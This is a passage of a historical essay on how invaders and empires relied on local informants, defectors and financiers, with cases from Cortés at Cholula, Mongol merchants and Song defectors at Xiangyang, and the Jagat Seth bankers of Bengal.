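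Only insiders know who resents whom, who will take a bribe and what their leaders plan. This knowledge can be more useful than a map, because an army can use it to take a town without a fight or avoid a trap. A defector such as Liu Zheng brings some of it with him, but it goes out of date after he leaves.

Information about plans is also harder to check, because people hide their plans and the few others who know them usually have something to gain from what the outsider does next. The outsider can ask a second insider, but that person may share the first one's grudge or have heard the story from him. If the informant warns of an attack, the outsider can wait to see whether it comes, but waiting may get him killed. If he strikes first, he will never find out whether the attack would have come.

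### The warning at Cholula

Cholula was a pilgrimage city, allied with Moctezuma and long hostile to Tlaxcala. When Moctezuma's messengers suggested in early October 1519 that Cortés go there next, the Tlaxcalan nobles begged him not to. In Cortés's account, translated in the American Historical Association's *Tlaxcalans Urge Cortés to Visit Cholula*, they said Moctezuma had stationed 50,000 men two leagues from the city. They also said the Cholulans had closed the main road, dug pits with sharp stakes along a new one to cripple the horses, and heaped stones on their roofs.

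Cortés went anyway, with a few hundred Spaniards, several thousand Totonacs and, according to Bautista y Lugo, 100,000 Tlaxcalans. Most of this army waited outside the city. Cortés wrote to Charles V that he saw the closed road, a few pits, several blocked streets and many piles of stones (letter excerpted in Fitch, 2004, *Cortés Meets Cholulans*). Over the next three days the Cholulans brought less and less food, and their nobles kept away.

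Then a local woman told Malintzin that Moctezuma's army was close, that the inhabitants had sent away their wives and children, and that Malintzin could save herself by going with her. Malintzin told Aguilar, who told Cortés. Cortés questioned a Cholulan man in secret and heard the same story.

On 18 October Cortés shut the city's nobles in a room and had a gun fired as the signal to attack the crowd near his quarters. Many in the crowd had come at his request to carry the expedition's baggage. The Tlaxcalans and Totonacs stormed in from outside and sacked the city. Cortés said more than 3,000 people died in two hours, while his accusers ten years later said 20,000.

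Díaz del Castillo told a much fuller story of the warning, which appears in *An Old Woman Warns Doña Marina of the Plot* (Fitch, 2004). In his version, the woman is a captain's wife who wants Malintzin, who is young, pretty and rich, to marry her son. Malintzin pretends to accept and asks for time to pack her jewels. She gets the woman to describe the plot, then asks, "how is it that you came to know about it?" The woman answers that her husband told her, and that Moctezuma had sent him a gilded drum. Two Cholulan priests had already confessed, and Malintzin had carried gifts of green stones to them.

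If Díaz was right, Malintzin was a skilled interrogator as well as an interpreter. Anyone questioning an informant should ask what she asked, because the answer separates what the informant saw from what others told her. But Díaz knew no Nahuatl, so he could at best have learned of this dialogue second-hand.

### Who was using whom

Historians disagree about whether there was a plot. If there was, Moctezuma was using the Cholulans to destroy the expedition, and Malintzin and her informant saved it. The pits and stones support this reading, if Cortés described them truthfully. But a city might also make such preparations as a huge army of its old enemies approached. Cortés could have checked one part of the warning by sending riders to look for the 50,000 men said to be two leagues away, but he mentions no attempt to do so in his account of those three days.

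The Tlaxcalans, the woman and the man he questioned all described a plot, but their agreement is strong confirmation only if they did not get the story from one another. Suppose each source has a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of reporting a plot when there is none. If the sources were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 125. If the woman and the man were both repeating a Tlaxcalan rumour, it would be one in five.

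A prisoner's confession adds little new information. Navarrete (2019), in *Rumores, miedo y violencia en el campamento español*, writes that Cortés tortured the accused Cholulans, and that torture in the Iberian legal tradition served to confirm what the interrogators already believed.

Navarrete also finds that in each case the people who warned Cortés were enemies of those they accused and could strengthen their own alliance with the Spaniards by warning him. In September the Totonacs of Cempoala told him that the Tlaxcalans were planning a night attack, which was his reason for mutilating the Tlaxcalans' messengers. By October the Tlaxcalans were his allies and were warning him about Cholula.

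The Mexica account in the Florentine Codex blames the Tlaxcalans for the massacre. In Lockhart's translation (*Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 11*), the Tlaxcalans hated the Cholulans and incited the Spaniards to kill them, and the victims came to the temple courtyard unarmed. The Mexica had an interest in this version, because if the Tlaxcalans invented the plot, Moctezuma was innocent of it. But the Tlaxcalans did gain from the massacre. Díaz, in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Attack Cholulans*, describes them plundering the city and taking prisoners while the Spaniards could not stop them.

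On this reading, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés against a rival, and Malintzin may have passed on their rumour in good faith. The *Lienzo de Tlaxcala* offers some support. According to Valdeón, it shows a version in which a priest revealed the plot to two Tlaxcalans, who then warned Malintzin. If that version is correct, even the information from inside Cholula reached her through the city's enemies.

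It is also possible that nobody set out to deceive the Spaniards. About 400 of them lived among hundreds or thousands of local porters, cooks and servants whose talk they could not understand. Navarrete argues that every conversation could therefore sound like a conspiracy. Malintzin then "confirmed" the rumour in the sense that Cortés trusted her enough to act on it.

The historian Ross Hassig, whom Valdeón quotes, thinks the story of the woman's warning was most likely a fabrication. At most three people, Malintzin, Aguilar and Cortés, could have known whether it was true, and it helped justify the killing under Spanish law. If so, Cortés used Malintzin's name to excuse a massacre that he and the Tlaxcalans wanted. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas thought the massacre's only purpose was to spread terror.

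Hassig is right that the story grew over time, but its core is in Cortés's own letter. In it, he gave much more space to the Tlaxcalan warnings and to what he had seen himself, and mentioned Malintzin only near the end. If he had invented her report as his main excuse, he would probably have emphasized it more.

The later legal evidence is partisan on both sides. In 1529 Vázquez de Tapia, who had taken part in the massacre but was by then an enemy of Cortés, said that the rumours of an ambush were false and that the Cholulans had received the Spaniards in peace and fed them. In 1534 Cortés produced 26 witnesses who supported his suspicions, including relatives and allies, but the court never passed sentence.

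In the most plausible account, the Tlaxcalans had warned of treachery before Cortés set out, the Cholulans had reason to prepare defences, and frightened Spaniards took those defences as proof of a plot. A real plot remains possible. Navarrete stresses that no attack came, but this is weak evidence against a plot because Cortés struck first.

The accusation was useful to Cortés whether or not it was true. In another part of the letter, translated by Fitch (2004) in *Moctezuma Asks Spaniards to Stay Put*, he says he told Moctezuma's envoys that the leaders of Cholula had blamed Moctezuma, whom he accused of breaking his word.

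### Merchants who carried news to the Mongols

Chinggis Khan, who founded the Mongol Empire in 1206, had much longer than Cortés to find informants. Many of his best were Muslim merchants, who controlled the trade between China and Central Asia. Karaduman (2024), in *Moğol İmparatorluğu Haber Teşkilâtında Tacirlerin Rolü*, writes that they knew the caravan routes from Iran to China and the state of the roads. They could also read, spoke the languages of the places they visited, and learned about politics there in the course of their work.

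Chinggis entertained merchants at his court and listened to them at length. Some may not have realised that they were supplying intelligence. A trader who complained about a governor's taxes or how badly a town paid its garrison would have told the khan something useful without meaning to betray anyone. Other merchants knowingly worked for the Mongols as spies or envoys. Merchants made good envoys because they could often travel where an official embassy could not, even in wartime.

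The Mongols gave merchants good reasons to help. Chinggis cleared bandits from the main roads and posted guards along the caravan routes. The Mongols also lent merchants money at low interest, and under Chinggis's successor Ögedei merchants could travel cheaply on the imperial relay system, with its stations of fresh horses. Merchants whose profits depended on Mongol roads had reason to give the khan accurate news. But they also stood to gain from wars that would open more roads, so they might have made a rich city sound weaker than it was. Because many caravans used the same routes, the khan could at least compare different merchants' reports.

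The relationship carried risks for the merchants too. In the spring of 1218 the Khwarazm Shah Muhammad, who ruled much of Central Asia and Iran, received an embassy from Chinggis that included Mahmud al-Khwarizmi. Mahmud came from Khwarazm, the shah's own country, and his ties there made him useful to Chinggis as an envoy but also gave the shah leverage over him. The shah pressed him for details of the Mongol army, and Mahmud gave in, though he answered guardedly.

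### The caravan at Otrar

Later that year a Mongol trading caravan of 450 men, nearly all of them Muslims by most accounts, reached Otrar, a city on the shah's frontier. The governor, Inalchuq, accused them of spying for Chinggis, seized their goods and killed all but a few. In an account in Fleet and Temple's *Indian Antiquary Vol 13*, Inalchuq wanted the goods from the start. He told the shah that the merchants were spies who were frightening people with hints of a coming catastrophe. The shah ordered him to watch them, but that did not satisfy Inalchuq.

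Karaduman treats the merchants as innocent. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Central Asian history* says there is no known evidence that they were spies, but that the roles of spy, merchant and envoy overlapped at the time. If the merchants had gone home, the Mongols would surely have asked them what they had seen. Inalchuq could not have found out whether they were spies even by searching every bale, because that depended on what they would remember and whom they would tell.

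The shah was hardly better informed. If the account in Fleet and Temple is right, he learned about the caravan from one of his own governors, who stood to gain the merchants' goods by calling them spies. Cortés had the same difficulty with the Tlaxcalans.

Chinggis demanded Inalchuq's punishment, did not get it and invaded. The Mongols besieged Otrar for five months, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ḡāyer Khan*, and executed Inalchuq in 1220. During the same war, Chinggis's son Jochi marched on the city of Jand. He sent ahead Husayn Hajji, who had served Chinggis for years, to pose as a merchant and learn about the enemy's forces. This mission shows that the Mongols were willing to use trade as a cover for spying, though it does not prove that the Otrar merchants were spies.

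### Runners, newswriters and secretaries in India

The East India Company took over an information system that Indian rulers had built. The historian C. A. Bayly described it in *Empire and Information* (1996), a study of intelligence in north India between 1780 and 1870. Runners called *harkaras* carried messages and spied for the Mughals and other rulers. Newswriters reported on events, and secretaries called *munshis* handled correspondence in Persian. Bankers' letters also carried news.

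Before the conquest, the East India Company's knowledge of India was patchy and mostly commercial. Roque (2016), reviewing Bayly's book, explains that the British gained control of north India partly by taking over local information networks and the people who worked in them. Bayly thought this was why they succeeded on the plains. But the networks were hard to control, and runners who served the British could turn against them, as they had turned against Mughal rulers.

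Indian rulers had better means of checking a report than the British did. According to Bayly, they had detailed knowledge of their own nobles, as well as "affective knowledge", which came from belonging to communities of marriage and belief. The British mostly lacked both. A ruler who heard that a nobleman was planning a revolt might know the man's debts and quarrels, and could ask a relative who had married into his family. A British official could ask another newswriter, but might be unable to tell whether the two were independent. He could also miss things in the reports he had, because the British never grasped the political hints in the ornate style of Persian letters.

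The British knew less about regions further from Delhi. In Nepal and Burma they could not penetrate local information systems, and Bayly links their failure to conquer the hill regions to this lack of intelligence. The comparison suggests that informants mattered, but it cannot show how much, because mountains and distance also made these wars harder. Bayly did not think every empire depended on local informants as heavily as the British did in India. He suggested that southern Africa was different, partly because it had a stronger settler community.

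Where officials lacked informants, they often relied on frightening stories. Bayly uses the term "information panics" for periodic British alarms about Thugs (supposed gangs of ritual stranglers), religious fanatics and poisoners of wells. He argues that they flourished where British authority was weakest and officials knew least about the people around them. The Spaniards at Cholula were in a similar position, though they had arrived only days before, while the British had governed parts of India for decades.

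After about 1830 the British relied more on their own administration and treated Indian knowledge as inferior to European education. Indians went on exchanging news and political arguments in circles that officials could not enter. The British failed to foresee the great rebellion that broke out across north India in 1857. Bayly attributes this partly to officials misunderstanding what their informants told them, so having informants was not enough. Roque credits the electric telegraph with allowing the British to survive the rebellion. They could use it to call for help quickly once the fighting had begun, but not to send a warning beforehand, because nobody on their side had understood that a revolt was coming.

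## Defectors: Chinese commanders in the Mongol conquest of the Song

An informant could tell a besieging army where a city's food came from, but a general who changed sides could cut off the food himself or open the gates. He might bring thousands of soldiers with him, and he knew which forts were weak and which of his old colleagues were unhappy. Hired boatmen and engineers brought labour and skill, but hiring them gave nobody inside the city a reason to follow. When a respected general defected, every officer who had served with him had to consider doing the same.

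A defection also changes the balance more than hiring a new unit does. Suppose two armies have ten regiments each. If the attacker hires an eleventh, it leads eleven to ten. If one of the defender's regiments defects instead, the attacker leads eleven to nine.

### Chinese generals in the north

The Mongols first recruited Chinese commanders in north China, which the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria, ruled as the Jin dynasty. Zhang Rou led local forces in Hebei as Jin authority broke down. He defected to the Mongols in 1218, sixteen years before they and the Song together destroyed the Jin. Shi Tianze, whose family in Hebei had also joined the Mongols early, became one of their most senior Chinese generals.

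These men and their troops were soon part of the Mongol army. When Möngke, Kublai's elder brother and predecessor as Great Khan, invaded Sichuan in 1258, a select force of northern Chinese troops went with him. 罗 (2023), in *扈从蒙哥汗征蜀之华北汉军将校考*, identifies 23 of its officers. Half of the force served as the khan's vanguard, while the other half took an eastern route under Shi Tianze. Kublai trusted such soldiers with his own safety. 井戸 (1982), in *元朝侍衛親軍の成立*, traces the core of his imperial guard to elite Chinese units he called to the capital while fighting another brother for the throne.

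### Why the south held out

Mongol cavalry could raid the countryside between Song cities, but the Song could supply those cities by boat. The Song fleet on the Yangtze was East Asia's first substantial navy, according to *Fir and Empire*, a history of China's forests and timber. The fleet included paddle-wheel ships that could travel against the current, and the Yangtze timber trade made new ships fairly cheap.

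A northern ruler had already tried to beat the Song navy by hiring skilled people. In 1159 the Jin emperor recruited shipwrights from south China, pressed 30,000 sailors into service and sent hundreds of thousands of conscripts to cut timber. Two years later a Song fleet defeated his main force of 600 ships off Shandong, partly with gunpowder bombs thrown by catapult. His shipwrights may have been skilled, but the Song had better crews.

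The Mongols did little better in 1259. Möngke died while besieging a hill fortress in Sichuan. Kublai, who was attacking Ezhou (now part of Wuhan) with heavy losses on both sides, hurried north to claim the throne, leaving the Song in control of the Yangtze.

### Liu Zheng's quarrel with his superiors

Liu Zheng was born in Jin territory and had already changed sides once, joining the Song as the Jin collapsed. His victories made him a leading general on the Sichuan frontier, but he was arrogant, and other Song generals resented him. According to Chinese Text Project's *劉整*, he defended Luzhou against Möngke's army and was furious when his superiors put his service in the lowest class of merit. When two of them, Yu Xing and Lü Wende, summoned him to headquarters, Liu was convinced that they meant to harm him, and nobody would hear his appeal.

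In 1261 Liu surrendered Luzhou to Kublai, along with fifteen commanderies and 300,000 households, according to Jay-Preston (1983) in *Loyalist Personalities and Activities in the Sung to Yuan Transition, ca. 1273-1300*. Liu blamed the southern generals and the chief minister, Jia Sidao, for discriminating against him. Jay-Preston finds signs that other generals from the north felt the same way, so his complaint may have been more than a defector's excuse. One of them, Zhang Shijie, nevertheless fought for the Song until 1279.

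Liu gave the Mongols many Song military secrets and urged them to concentrate on Xiangyang. According to the Digital Silk Road Project's *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, the twin cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng stood where two routes to the south met, one down the Han River from Shaanxi and the other from Beijing and Shanxi. The Han flows into the Yangtze, so an army that held the cities could ship men and food into the middle of Song territory without fighting its way through Sichuan.

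Liu helped the Mongols more by judging which loss would hurt the Song most than by pointing out Xiangyang, which they had already attacked in the 1230s. A Mongol general could see from the failure in Sichuan that they needed a new plan, but Liu had spent years on the Song side and could say how Song commanders would probably respond to it.

### The river fleet

Kublai began building a fleet before the siege. *Fir and Empire* describes orders in 1265 for ships at Beijing and Kaifeng, on the Shandong coast, and just upriver from Xiangyang. Kublai put Zhang Xi, an experienced naval officer from Shandong, in charge. In the same year the Mongols captured 146 Song warships in Sichuan, according to the magazine site HistoryNet. The reported additions to the fleet then grew quickly.

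| Date | Reported addition to the Mongol fleet | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1265 | 146 captured Song warships | HistoryNet |
| By August 1269 | 500 river junks, built by Shi Shu's troops | Hanson |
| About 1270 | Order for 5,000 warships and 70,000 men | *Fir and Empire* |
| 1273 | 2,000 warships | *Fir and Empire* |
| 1274 | 800 ships from Kaifeng | *Fir and Empire* |

The figures of 500 and 5,000 may both be right, even though they look like two versions of one number. *Fir and Empire* estimates the whole fleet at about 6,000 craft in 1274. Subtracting the 2,800 ships of the last two years leaves about 3,200 when Xiangyang fell. According to the book, the fleet had nearly quadrupled during the siege, so it must have begun with about 800, which is close to Shi Shu's 500 junks plus the captured ships. If this arithmetic is roughly right, either the yards never delivered all 5,000 or the Mongols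 lost a great many of them.

The figures of 5,000 ships and 70,000 men also appear in Liu Zheng's biography in the *Yuan History*, the official history of Kublai's dynasty. Its compilers sometimes relied on what a general's family had written about him, so round numbers in such a biography are somewhat suspect.

The Chinese Text Project credits Liu with building fine warships and training their crews in 1270. According to HistoryNet, Chinese defectors trained 70,000 Mongols as sailors and marines, but that account also places the twin cities on the wrong river, and most of the trainees were probably Chinese. Shi Shu's men were almost all Chinese infantry, and *Fir and Empire* describes the early fleet as a branch of Kublai's north Chinese army. Nearly all of Kublai's leading shipwrights were former Jin officers.

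Kublai already had yards, an admiral and shipwrights, so he would have had a fleet without Liu. But Liu could teach the crews how the Song navy fought. The Jin emperor's hired shipwrights could not have taught this in 1161 unless they had served in it.

### What broke Xiangyang

The Mongols advanced on the cities in late 1267 and surrounded them the following year. When the siege dragged on, Kublai sent Shi Tianze to inspect it. Shi recommended a rampart between two forts downriver to stop Song boats, and authorised 20,000 more troops. In March 1270 the Song commander Lü Wenhuan, Lü Wende's brother, tried to break out with 10,000 men and failed. Fan Wenhu led a relief fleet that October and lost 2,000 men and thirty boats. The Song lost 2,000 more men in another relief attempt in August 1271.

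The 3,000 men who broke through in September 1272 could not get out. HistoryNet reports that a Song defector warned the Mongols that they were coming, and the Mongols lit straw along the banks to see the boats at night. They captured many of the men and killed their commander.

Historians explain the fall of the cities in different ways. Hanson emphasises the counterweight trebuchets that Isma'il and Ala al-Din built, which the Mongols moved across the river to Xiangyang after Fancheng fell. Jay-Preston thinks the cities fell mostly because the Mongols had cut off their supplies, especially salt and firewood. HistoryNet considers the decisive step to be destroying the floating bridge that let each city reinforce the other. The Mongol fleet burned dozens of Song warships defending the bridge while troops on shore destroyed it, and the Mongol armies then overwhelmed Fancheng.

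These explanations are compatible. Trebuchets could break walls but couldn't stop grain boats from coming upriver at night. The fleet could stop most of the boats, but the garrisons still held out for more than three years after its first victory. Defectors and northern Chinese officers made the blockade possible, and specialists from the Middle East helped to end it.

Lü Wenhuan held Xiangyang for about a month after Fancheng fell. The Mongols had massacred the people of Fancheng and, according to HistoryNet, piled 10,000 corpses into a wall along the river where Xiangyang's defenders could see it. They also offered Lü good terms. War History Online's *Six Years & a Pile of Bones*, a popular account, adds that they moved Liu Zheng far to the rear to avoid offending the Lü family. This detail needs better evidence, but it is plausible, because Liu had fled from Lü Wende and a general might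 not want to surrender to his family's enemy.

### How one surrender led to others

Lü Wenhuan surrendered in March 1273 and then fought for the Mongols. The Song court assured his relatives that it still trusted them, but three who were senior generals soon changed sides too. They were his nephew Lü Shikui, his cousin Lü Wenfu and Fan Wenhu, who had married into the family.

Lü's example was persuasive because the Mongols gave him a command even though he had fought them for five years. A general who surrendered on the first day could expect to do at least as well. Lü's relatives had another reason to defect, because even if the Song court promised that it did not suspect them, it might stop trusting them after the next defeat.

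Social scientists call a chain of decisions like this a cascade. Suppose ten commanders along a river will each surrender once enough others have. The first needs nobody to go before him, the second needs one surrender, the third needs two, and so on, so all ten surrender. If the second commander is slightly more stubborn and waits for two surrenders, only the first surrenders, because everyone else needs at least two. That small change in one commander reduces the enemy's gain from ten cities to one. A defector with many relatives and former subordinates matters because he can make several commanders less stubborn at once.

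Song generals had many reasons for discontent. From 1262 Jia Sidao's government audited the accounts of past campaigns and made generals repay any unauthorised spending themselves. Some had been trading with army money or drawing pay for nonexistent soldiers, but the audit ruined innocent men too. Xie Fangde, one of these innocent men, still raised troops for the Song in 1275, so grievance did not always lead to defection.

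The Mongols also treated defectors better, giving them important commands while the Song offered little more than modest sinecures. The Song won over many people this way, but Jay-Preston notes that none were high-ranking commanders.

In October 1274 Kublai's general Bayan gathered 200,000 men at Xiangyang, with Lü Wenhuan and Liu Zheng among his officers. The cascade of surrenders did not start at once. Bayan's first target, Yingzhou, had more than 100,000 defenders, so he gave up the siege and went around it. Two smaller places, Shayang and Xincheng, held out for a long time before he crushed them. His fleet went down the Han, got around two Song fleets and burned more than 3,000 ships. In January 1275 Ezhou's commander, Cheng Pengfei, surrendered after a ten-day siege and joined the Mongols.

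After that, the cities along the Yangtze fell quickly. Many of their commanders had served under the Lü family. Lü Shikui surrendered Jiangzhou, and Fan Wenhu surrendered Anqing. By the time Jia Sidao arrived with an army of 70,000, the Mongols held much of the river above him. He offered peace, Bayan refused, and the Song lost over 2,000 ships in the battle that followed.

Chen Yizhong, who succeeded Jia as the leading figure at court, tried to win back the generals who had surrendered. He admitted that they had reason to be angry, promised to forgive them and offered them their old posts if they returned. Anyone who recaptured a prefecture could govern it. The offer came too late, and Bayan made it dangerous to accept. Changzhou had returned to the Song in 1275 while he was away in the north, and when he retook the city he had the whole population killed.

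The court surrendered the capital, Hangzhou, in February 1276. Bayan sent officers to spread the news through the surrounding region so that other cities would surrender too (Chu 2015, *The Making of Iconic Disloyalty*). Kublai put Fan Wenhu and a Mongol general in charge of the old capital region.

Military defectors gained more than civilian ones. Chu reports that the commanders Lü Wenhuan and Fan Wenhu received higher office and had more influence than any of the civilians. Liu Mengyan, who had been chief councillor, the highest post in the Song civil service, spent nearly a year in Kublai's capital without a job and had to beg a former colleague to recommend him. Kublai could use the commanders' troops and friends. Liu had no army, and the Song government in Hangzhou had already fallen, so he could not help bring it down.

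### Pu Shougeng and the last Song fleet

Song loyalists escaped from Hangzhou with two young princes and continued the war from the southeast coast. They now needed ships and a port more than city walls. The Mongols had taken nearly 800 seagoing ships from the Song, built a hundred more modeled on a captured warship, and recruited two pirate chiefs who brought 500 large vessels and thousands of sailors.

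Pu Shougeng, a merchant from a Muslim family of foreign origin, ran the maritime trade office at Quanzhou, a major Chinese port. The Song had long depended on men like him, and in 1127 the government had commandeered more than 600 merchant ships from Fujian and Guangdong to defend the coast. When the fleeing court reached Quanzhou in late 1276, the Song commander Zhang Shijie was short of ships and seized Pu's vessels and goods. Pu turned against the Song, killed members of the imperial clan living in the city and handed the port to the Mongols. Zhang besieged Quanzhou the next year but failed to retake it.

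Pu changed sides when the Song were plainly losing and might have done so anyway, but Zhang gave him a personal reason to do it at once. Pu's defection helped the Mongols mainly by depriving the loyalists of a rich harbour when they had few left.

The war ended on 19 March 1279 in a sea battle at Yamen, on the coast of Guangdong. Zhang Hongfan, Zhang Rou's son, commanded the Mongol fleet and destroyed the Song fleet under Zhang Shijie. The last Song emperor, a small boy, drowned. The two commanders were not related, but Zhang Shijie also came from Hebei and had once served the Mongols under Zhang Rou. He had defected to the Song to escape punishment for a crime.

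### Zhang Hongfan and the engineers

Zhang Hongfan was Chinese and finished off a Chinese dynasty, but he did not defect from the Song, because he never served it. He was born in 1238, twenty years after his father joined the Mongols, in a province that the Song had not ruled for more than a century. Some later retellings call him a traitor, a charge with the same weakness as the one against Malintzin.

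Shi Shu and Zhang Xi were also northerners in Mongol service. Counting all such men as defectors makes it seem that the Song fell mostly because their own officers betrayed them. Without them, the list of defectors is much shorter and includes Liu Zheng, Lü Wenhuan and his relatives, Cheng Pengfei, Pu Shougeng and many lesser commanders. Zhang Rou had defected from the Jin, but by his son's time the Mongols had Chinese generals of their own.

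Isma'il and Ala al-Din had no Song loyalties to abandon either. Kublai asked for siege experts in 1271, and his nephew sent the two men and their families across Asia on the imperial relay system. Fancheng fell in early 1273, so Kublai got the siege skills he lacked within about two years. They were easy to import because a trebuchet works the same way in Hubei as in Iraq. Nobody in Persia could have told Kublai which Song generals hated Jia Sidao, or persuaded Fan Wenhu to give up Anqing.

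### Did defectors cause Mongol success or follow it?

Generals often join the side that seems to be winning. If every Song defector did so, their defections resulted from Mongol victories and do little to explain those victories. The order of events supports this view for some defectors. Lü Wenhuan surrendered only after Fancheng had fallen, and Cheng Pengfei only after the Mongols had beaten the Song fleet and reached Ezhou. Pu Shougeng waited until the capital had fallen.

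Liu Zheng was an exception, because he had little reason to think the Mongols were about to win when he changed sides in 1261. They had just abandoned two campaigns, their previous khan was dead, and Kublai was fighting his brother. Kublai had also sent an envoy to the Song to arrange a ceasefire. Liu was, however, afraid of his own superiors.

In 1262, Li Tan, who held Shandong for the Mongols, defected to the Song with three prefectures. Kublai's army defeated and executed him within months, and the Song gained nothing lasting. A defector can give an outsider an opportunity, but only a strong enough outsider can use it. Kublai committed years and thousands of ships to the strategy that Liu recommended.

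The sources may also make some defections look later than they were. Chu gives the example of Wang Shixian, a Jin general. The *Yuan History* describes him as a loyal man who surrendered after his dynasty had collapsed, to save the people of his town, while the official history of the Jin describes him as a rebel who seized a city and gave it to the Mongols. The eighteenth-century historian Qian Daxin preferred the Jin version and traced the other to the Wang family's records. Other families had the same motive to describe an ambitious defector as a reluctant one, so the written record probably exaggerates how often defectors waited for the Mongols to win.

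The surrenders of early 1275 were both a result of Mongol success and a cause of more. Bayan had to reach the Yangtze before anyone there would surrender to him. But several river cities had gone over before he defeated Jia Sidao's army, and Jia had to fight without them. Bayan had the men and ships to take these cities by force, one after another, but Xiangyang and Fancheng had taken about five years, and three more sieges of that length would have kept him on the river until about 1290.

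## Financiers: Indian bankers and the East India Company

Kublai could keep an army outside Xiangyang for years because he taxed all of north China. The East India Company in the 1750s was a trading firm that governed only a few ports and the villages around them, so it had no comparable income. It borrowed much of its working cash from Indian bankers, who also lent to the rulers it fought.

Even a rich ruler could run out of money in a war. Soldiers needed pay all year, but peasants paid tax after the harvest, and Bengal's big landholders, or *zamindars*, settled their accounts with the government once a year. A ruler who had to fight in between borrowed against the next payment. *Capitalists and Companies* (Anand, 2020) reports that Alivardi Khan, the grandfather and predecessor of Siraj-ud-Daulah, was desperate for money to pay his troops in 1747. He was defending Bengal against the Marathas,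 a confederacy from western India. Armed men could also take money from bankers by force. When Maratha raiders plundered the biggest bank in Bengal in 1742, some of Alivardi's own soldiers probably robbed it too.

Silver was slow and dangerous to move. A million rupees weighed more than eleven tonnes. Bengal's yearly tribute to the Mughal emperor used to travel to Delhi in wagons with an armed escort, and during the succession wars of 1707 and 1712 one of the contenders seized it. In 1720 a revolt held up the convoy at Patna for months.

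### How a hundi worked

A *hundi* was an Indian bill of exchange, a written order from one banker to another to pay a sum of money. Suppose a merchant in Murshidabad, the capital of Bengal, owes 10,000 rupees in Delhi. He gives a local banker 10,100 rupees, and the banker writes a hundi telling his partner in Delhi to pay the merchant's creditor 10,000. The merchant sends the hundi by courier, and the partner pays from his own cash. No silver leaves Bengal, so robbers can't steal it on the way. If a Delhi cloth dealer needs 10,000 rupees in Murshidabad that month, he buys a hundi going the other way, which cancels the debt between the two bankers.

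A hundi could also serve as a loan. Suppose an army paymaster needs cash immediately, but his employer's money is in Calcutta. A banker gives him 9,800 rupees in return for a hundi on Calcutta for 10,000, payable in two months. The banker earns about 2% over two months, or about 12% a year. These sums are invented, but bankers in Bengal did charge 12% on some loans.

The system depended on bankers trusting one another across hundreds of miles. Many leading bankers were Marwaris, merchant families from what is now Rajasthan who had settled in towns across India. Their firms lent to each other on demand, "even at midnight", and worked out the interest once a year. Branch (2016), in *Calcutta and J.Z. Holwell, a Man on the Periphery*, adds that the Jains, the small religious minority to which the greatest Bengal bankers belonged, would expel a member who cheated, because he endangered everyone's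 reputation. A foreign company could not easily build such a network, though it could buy hundis from one. The bankers' letters sometimes brought them news from Delhi before it reached the government of Bengal.

### The bank at Murshidabad

The Jagat Seths came from a Marwari family that moved to Patna in 1652. Company traders were among the first customers of Hiranand Saho, the family's founder in Patna. He lent them money to buy saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. His son Manek Chand befriended Murshid Quli Khan, the official who reorganised Bengal's taxes and became its first independent nawab. ThePrint's *Bengal banker Jagat Seth who gave loans to East India Company* puts the firm's wealth in the early eighteenth century at about 140 million rupees. "Jagat Seth", or banker of the world, was a title given by the Mughal emperor. Manek Chand's nephew Fateh Chand held it when the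 family was most powerful.

Fateh Chand had three main sources of income. His firm handled about two thirds of the province's revenue, and it lent to zamindars who could not pay their taxes on time, at up to 12%. It sent at least part of the tribute to Delhi by hundi, so the nawab no longer had to worry about convoys but became dependent on one family. It also controlled the mints at Murshidabad and Dhaka. Coins lost value when a new ruler came in, so people sold their old rupees at a discount to the Seths, who melted them down and struck new ones.

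The mint gave the Seths great power over the Company. Ships from Europe brought silver to pay for Bengal's cloth, but most local merchants would not accept bullion. The nawabs refused to let the Company strike coins in Calcutta or use the mint at Murshidabad, so it had to sell its silver to the Seths at whatever price they offered. In 1736, after the Company had brought in less silver for minting, the government cut the exchange value of the southern rupees the British used, reportedly at Fateh Chand's request.

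He also lent to the Company, which borrowed an average of 400,000 rupees a year from the firm between 1718 and 1730, according to the historian William Dalrymple's essay *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* in Outlook India. In the 1740s Fateh Chand lowered the rate from 12% to 9%, which would save 12,000 rupees a year on a loan of that size. But when Kantu, an Indian agent of the Company, defaulted, Fateh Chand wanted the Company to cover the debt. It refused, and the nawab put its representatives under house arrest. Fateh Chand stopped lending to the British for a time and made sure they could not hire new agents. Another courtier told the British that the nawab regarded the banker's estate as "the King's treasure".

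But the Seths had almost no armed force of their own. Anand argues that only soldiers could protect their monopoly, so they always needed a partner with an army, and that until 1757 the nawabs were that partner. This gave the family a strong interest in who became nawab. In 1727 it helped one claimant win quick approval from Delhi over the late nawab's chosen heir, and about twelve years later it helped Alivardi overthrow that claimant's successor.

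### The plot against Siraj-ud-Daulah

Siraj succeeded Alivardi in 1756 and soon quarrelled with the family. Fateh Chand's grandsons, Mahtab Rai and Swaroop Chand, now ran the bank. Siraj wanted 30 million rupees for a war against his cousin Shaukat Jang, and reportedly struck Mahtab Rai in the face when the banker said it was impossible. Anand treats the blow as a rumour. The bankers' fear of losing their fortune is better attested. Siraj had already seized an aunt's treasure, so they hired 2,000 guards and never went out in Murshidabad at the same time.

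The Seths then looked for another nawab, as the family had done before. Their first choice, Shaukat Jang, died in battle. The Week, drawing on the historian N. K. Sinha, reports that they next backed the general Yar Latif Khan and later persuaded him to support Mir Jafar, who had commanded troops under Alivardi and seemed easy to manage. They could now also consider British military force, since Clive had retaken Calcutta and, in March 1757, captured the French post at Chandernagore. On 16 April he wrote to the Seths about the blessings of trade, asked for their help with the nawab, and said his whole army stood ready to "save" Siraj.

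In the treaty he signed in early June, Mir Jafar promised to pay, once he was nawab:

| Recipient | Rupees |
|---|---|
| The East India Company, for its losses and war costs | 10,000,000 |
| English inhabitants of Calcutta | 5,000,000 |
| Hindu, Muslim and other inhabitants | 2,000,000 |
| Armenian inhabitants | 700,000 |
| Total | 17,700,000 |

The total was about 44 times what the Company had borrowed from the Seths in an average year in the 1720s. It excluded separate gifts to the army, the navy and the Company's leading men. Ghulam Husain Khan, a relative of Alivardi, wrote in a Persian chronicle that the conspirators offered the British 30 million rupees. According to The Week, the figure may be exaggerated, but the Seths very likely did pay.

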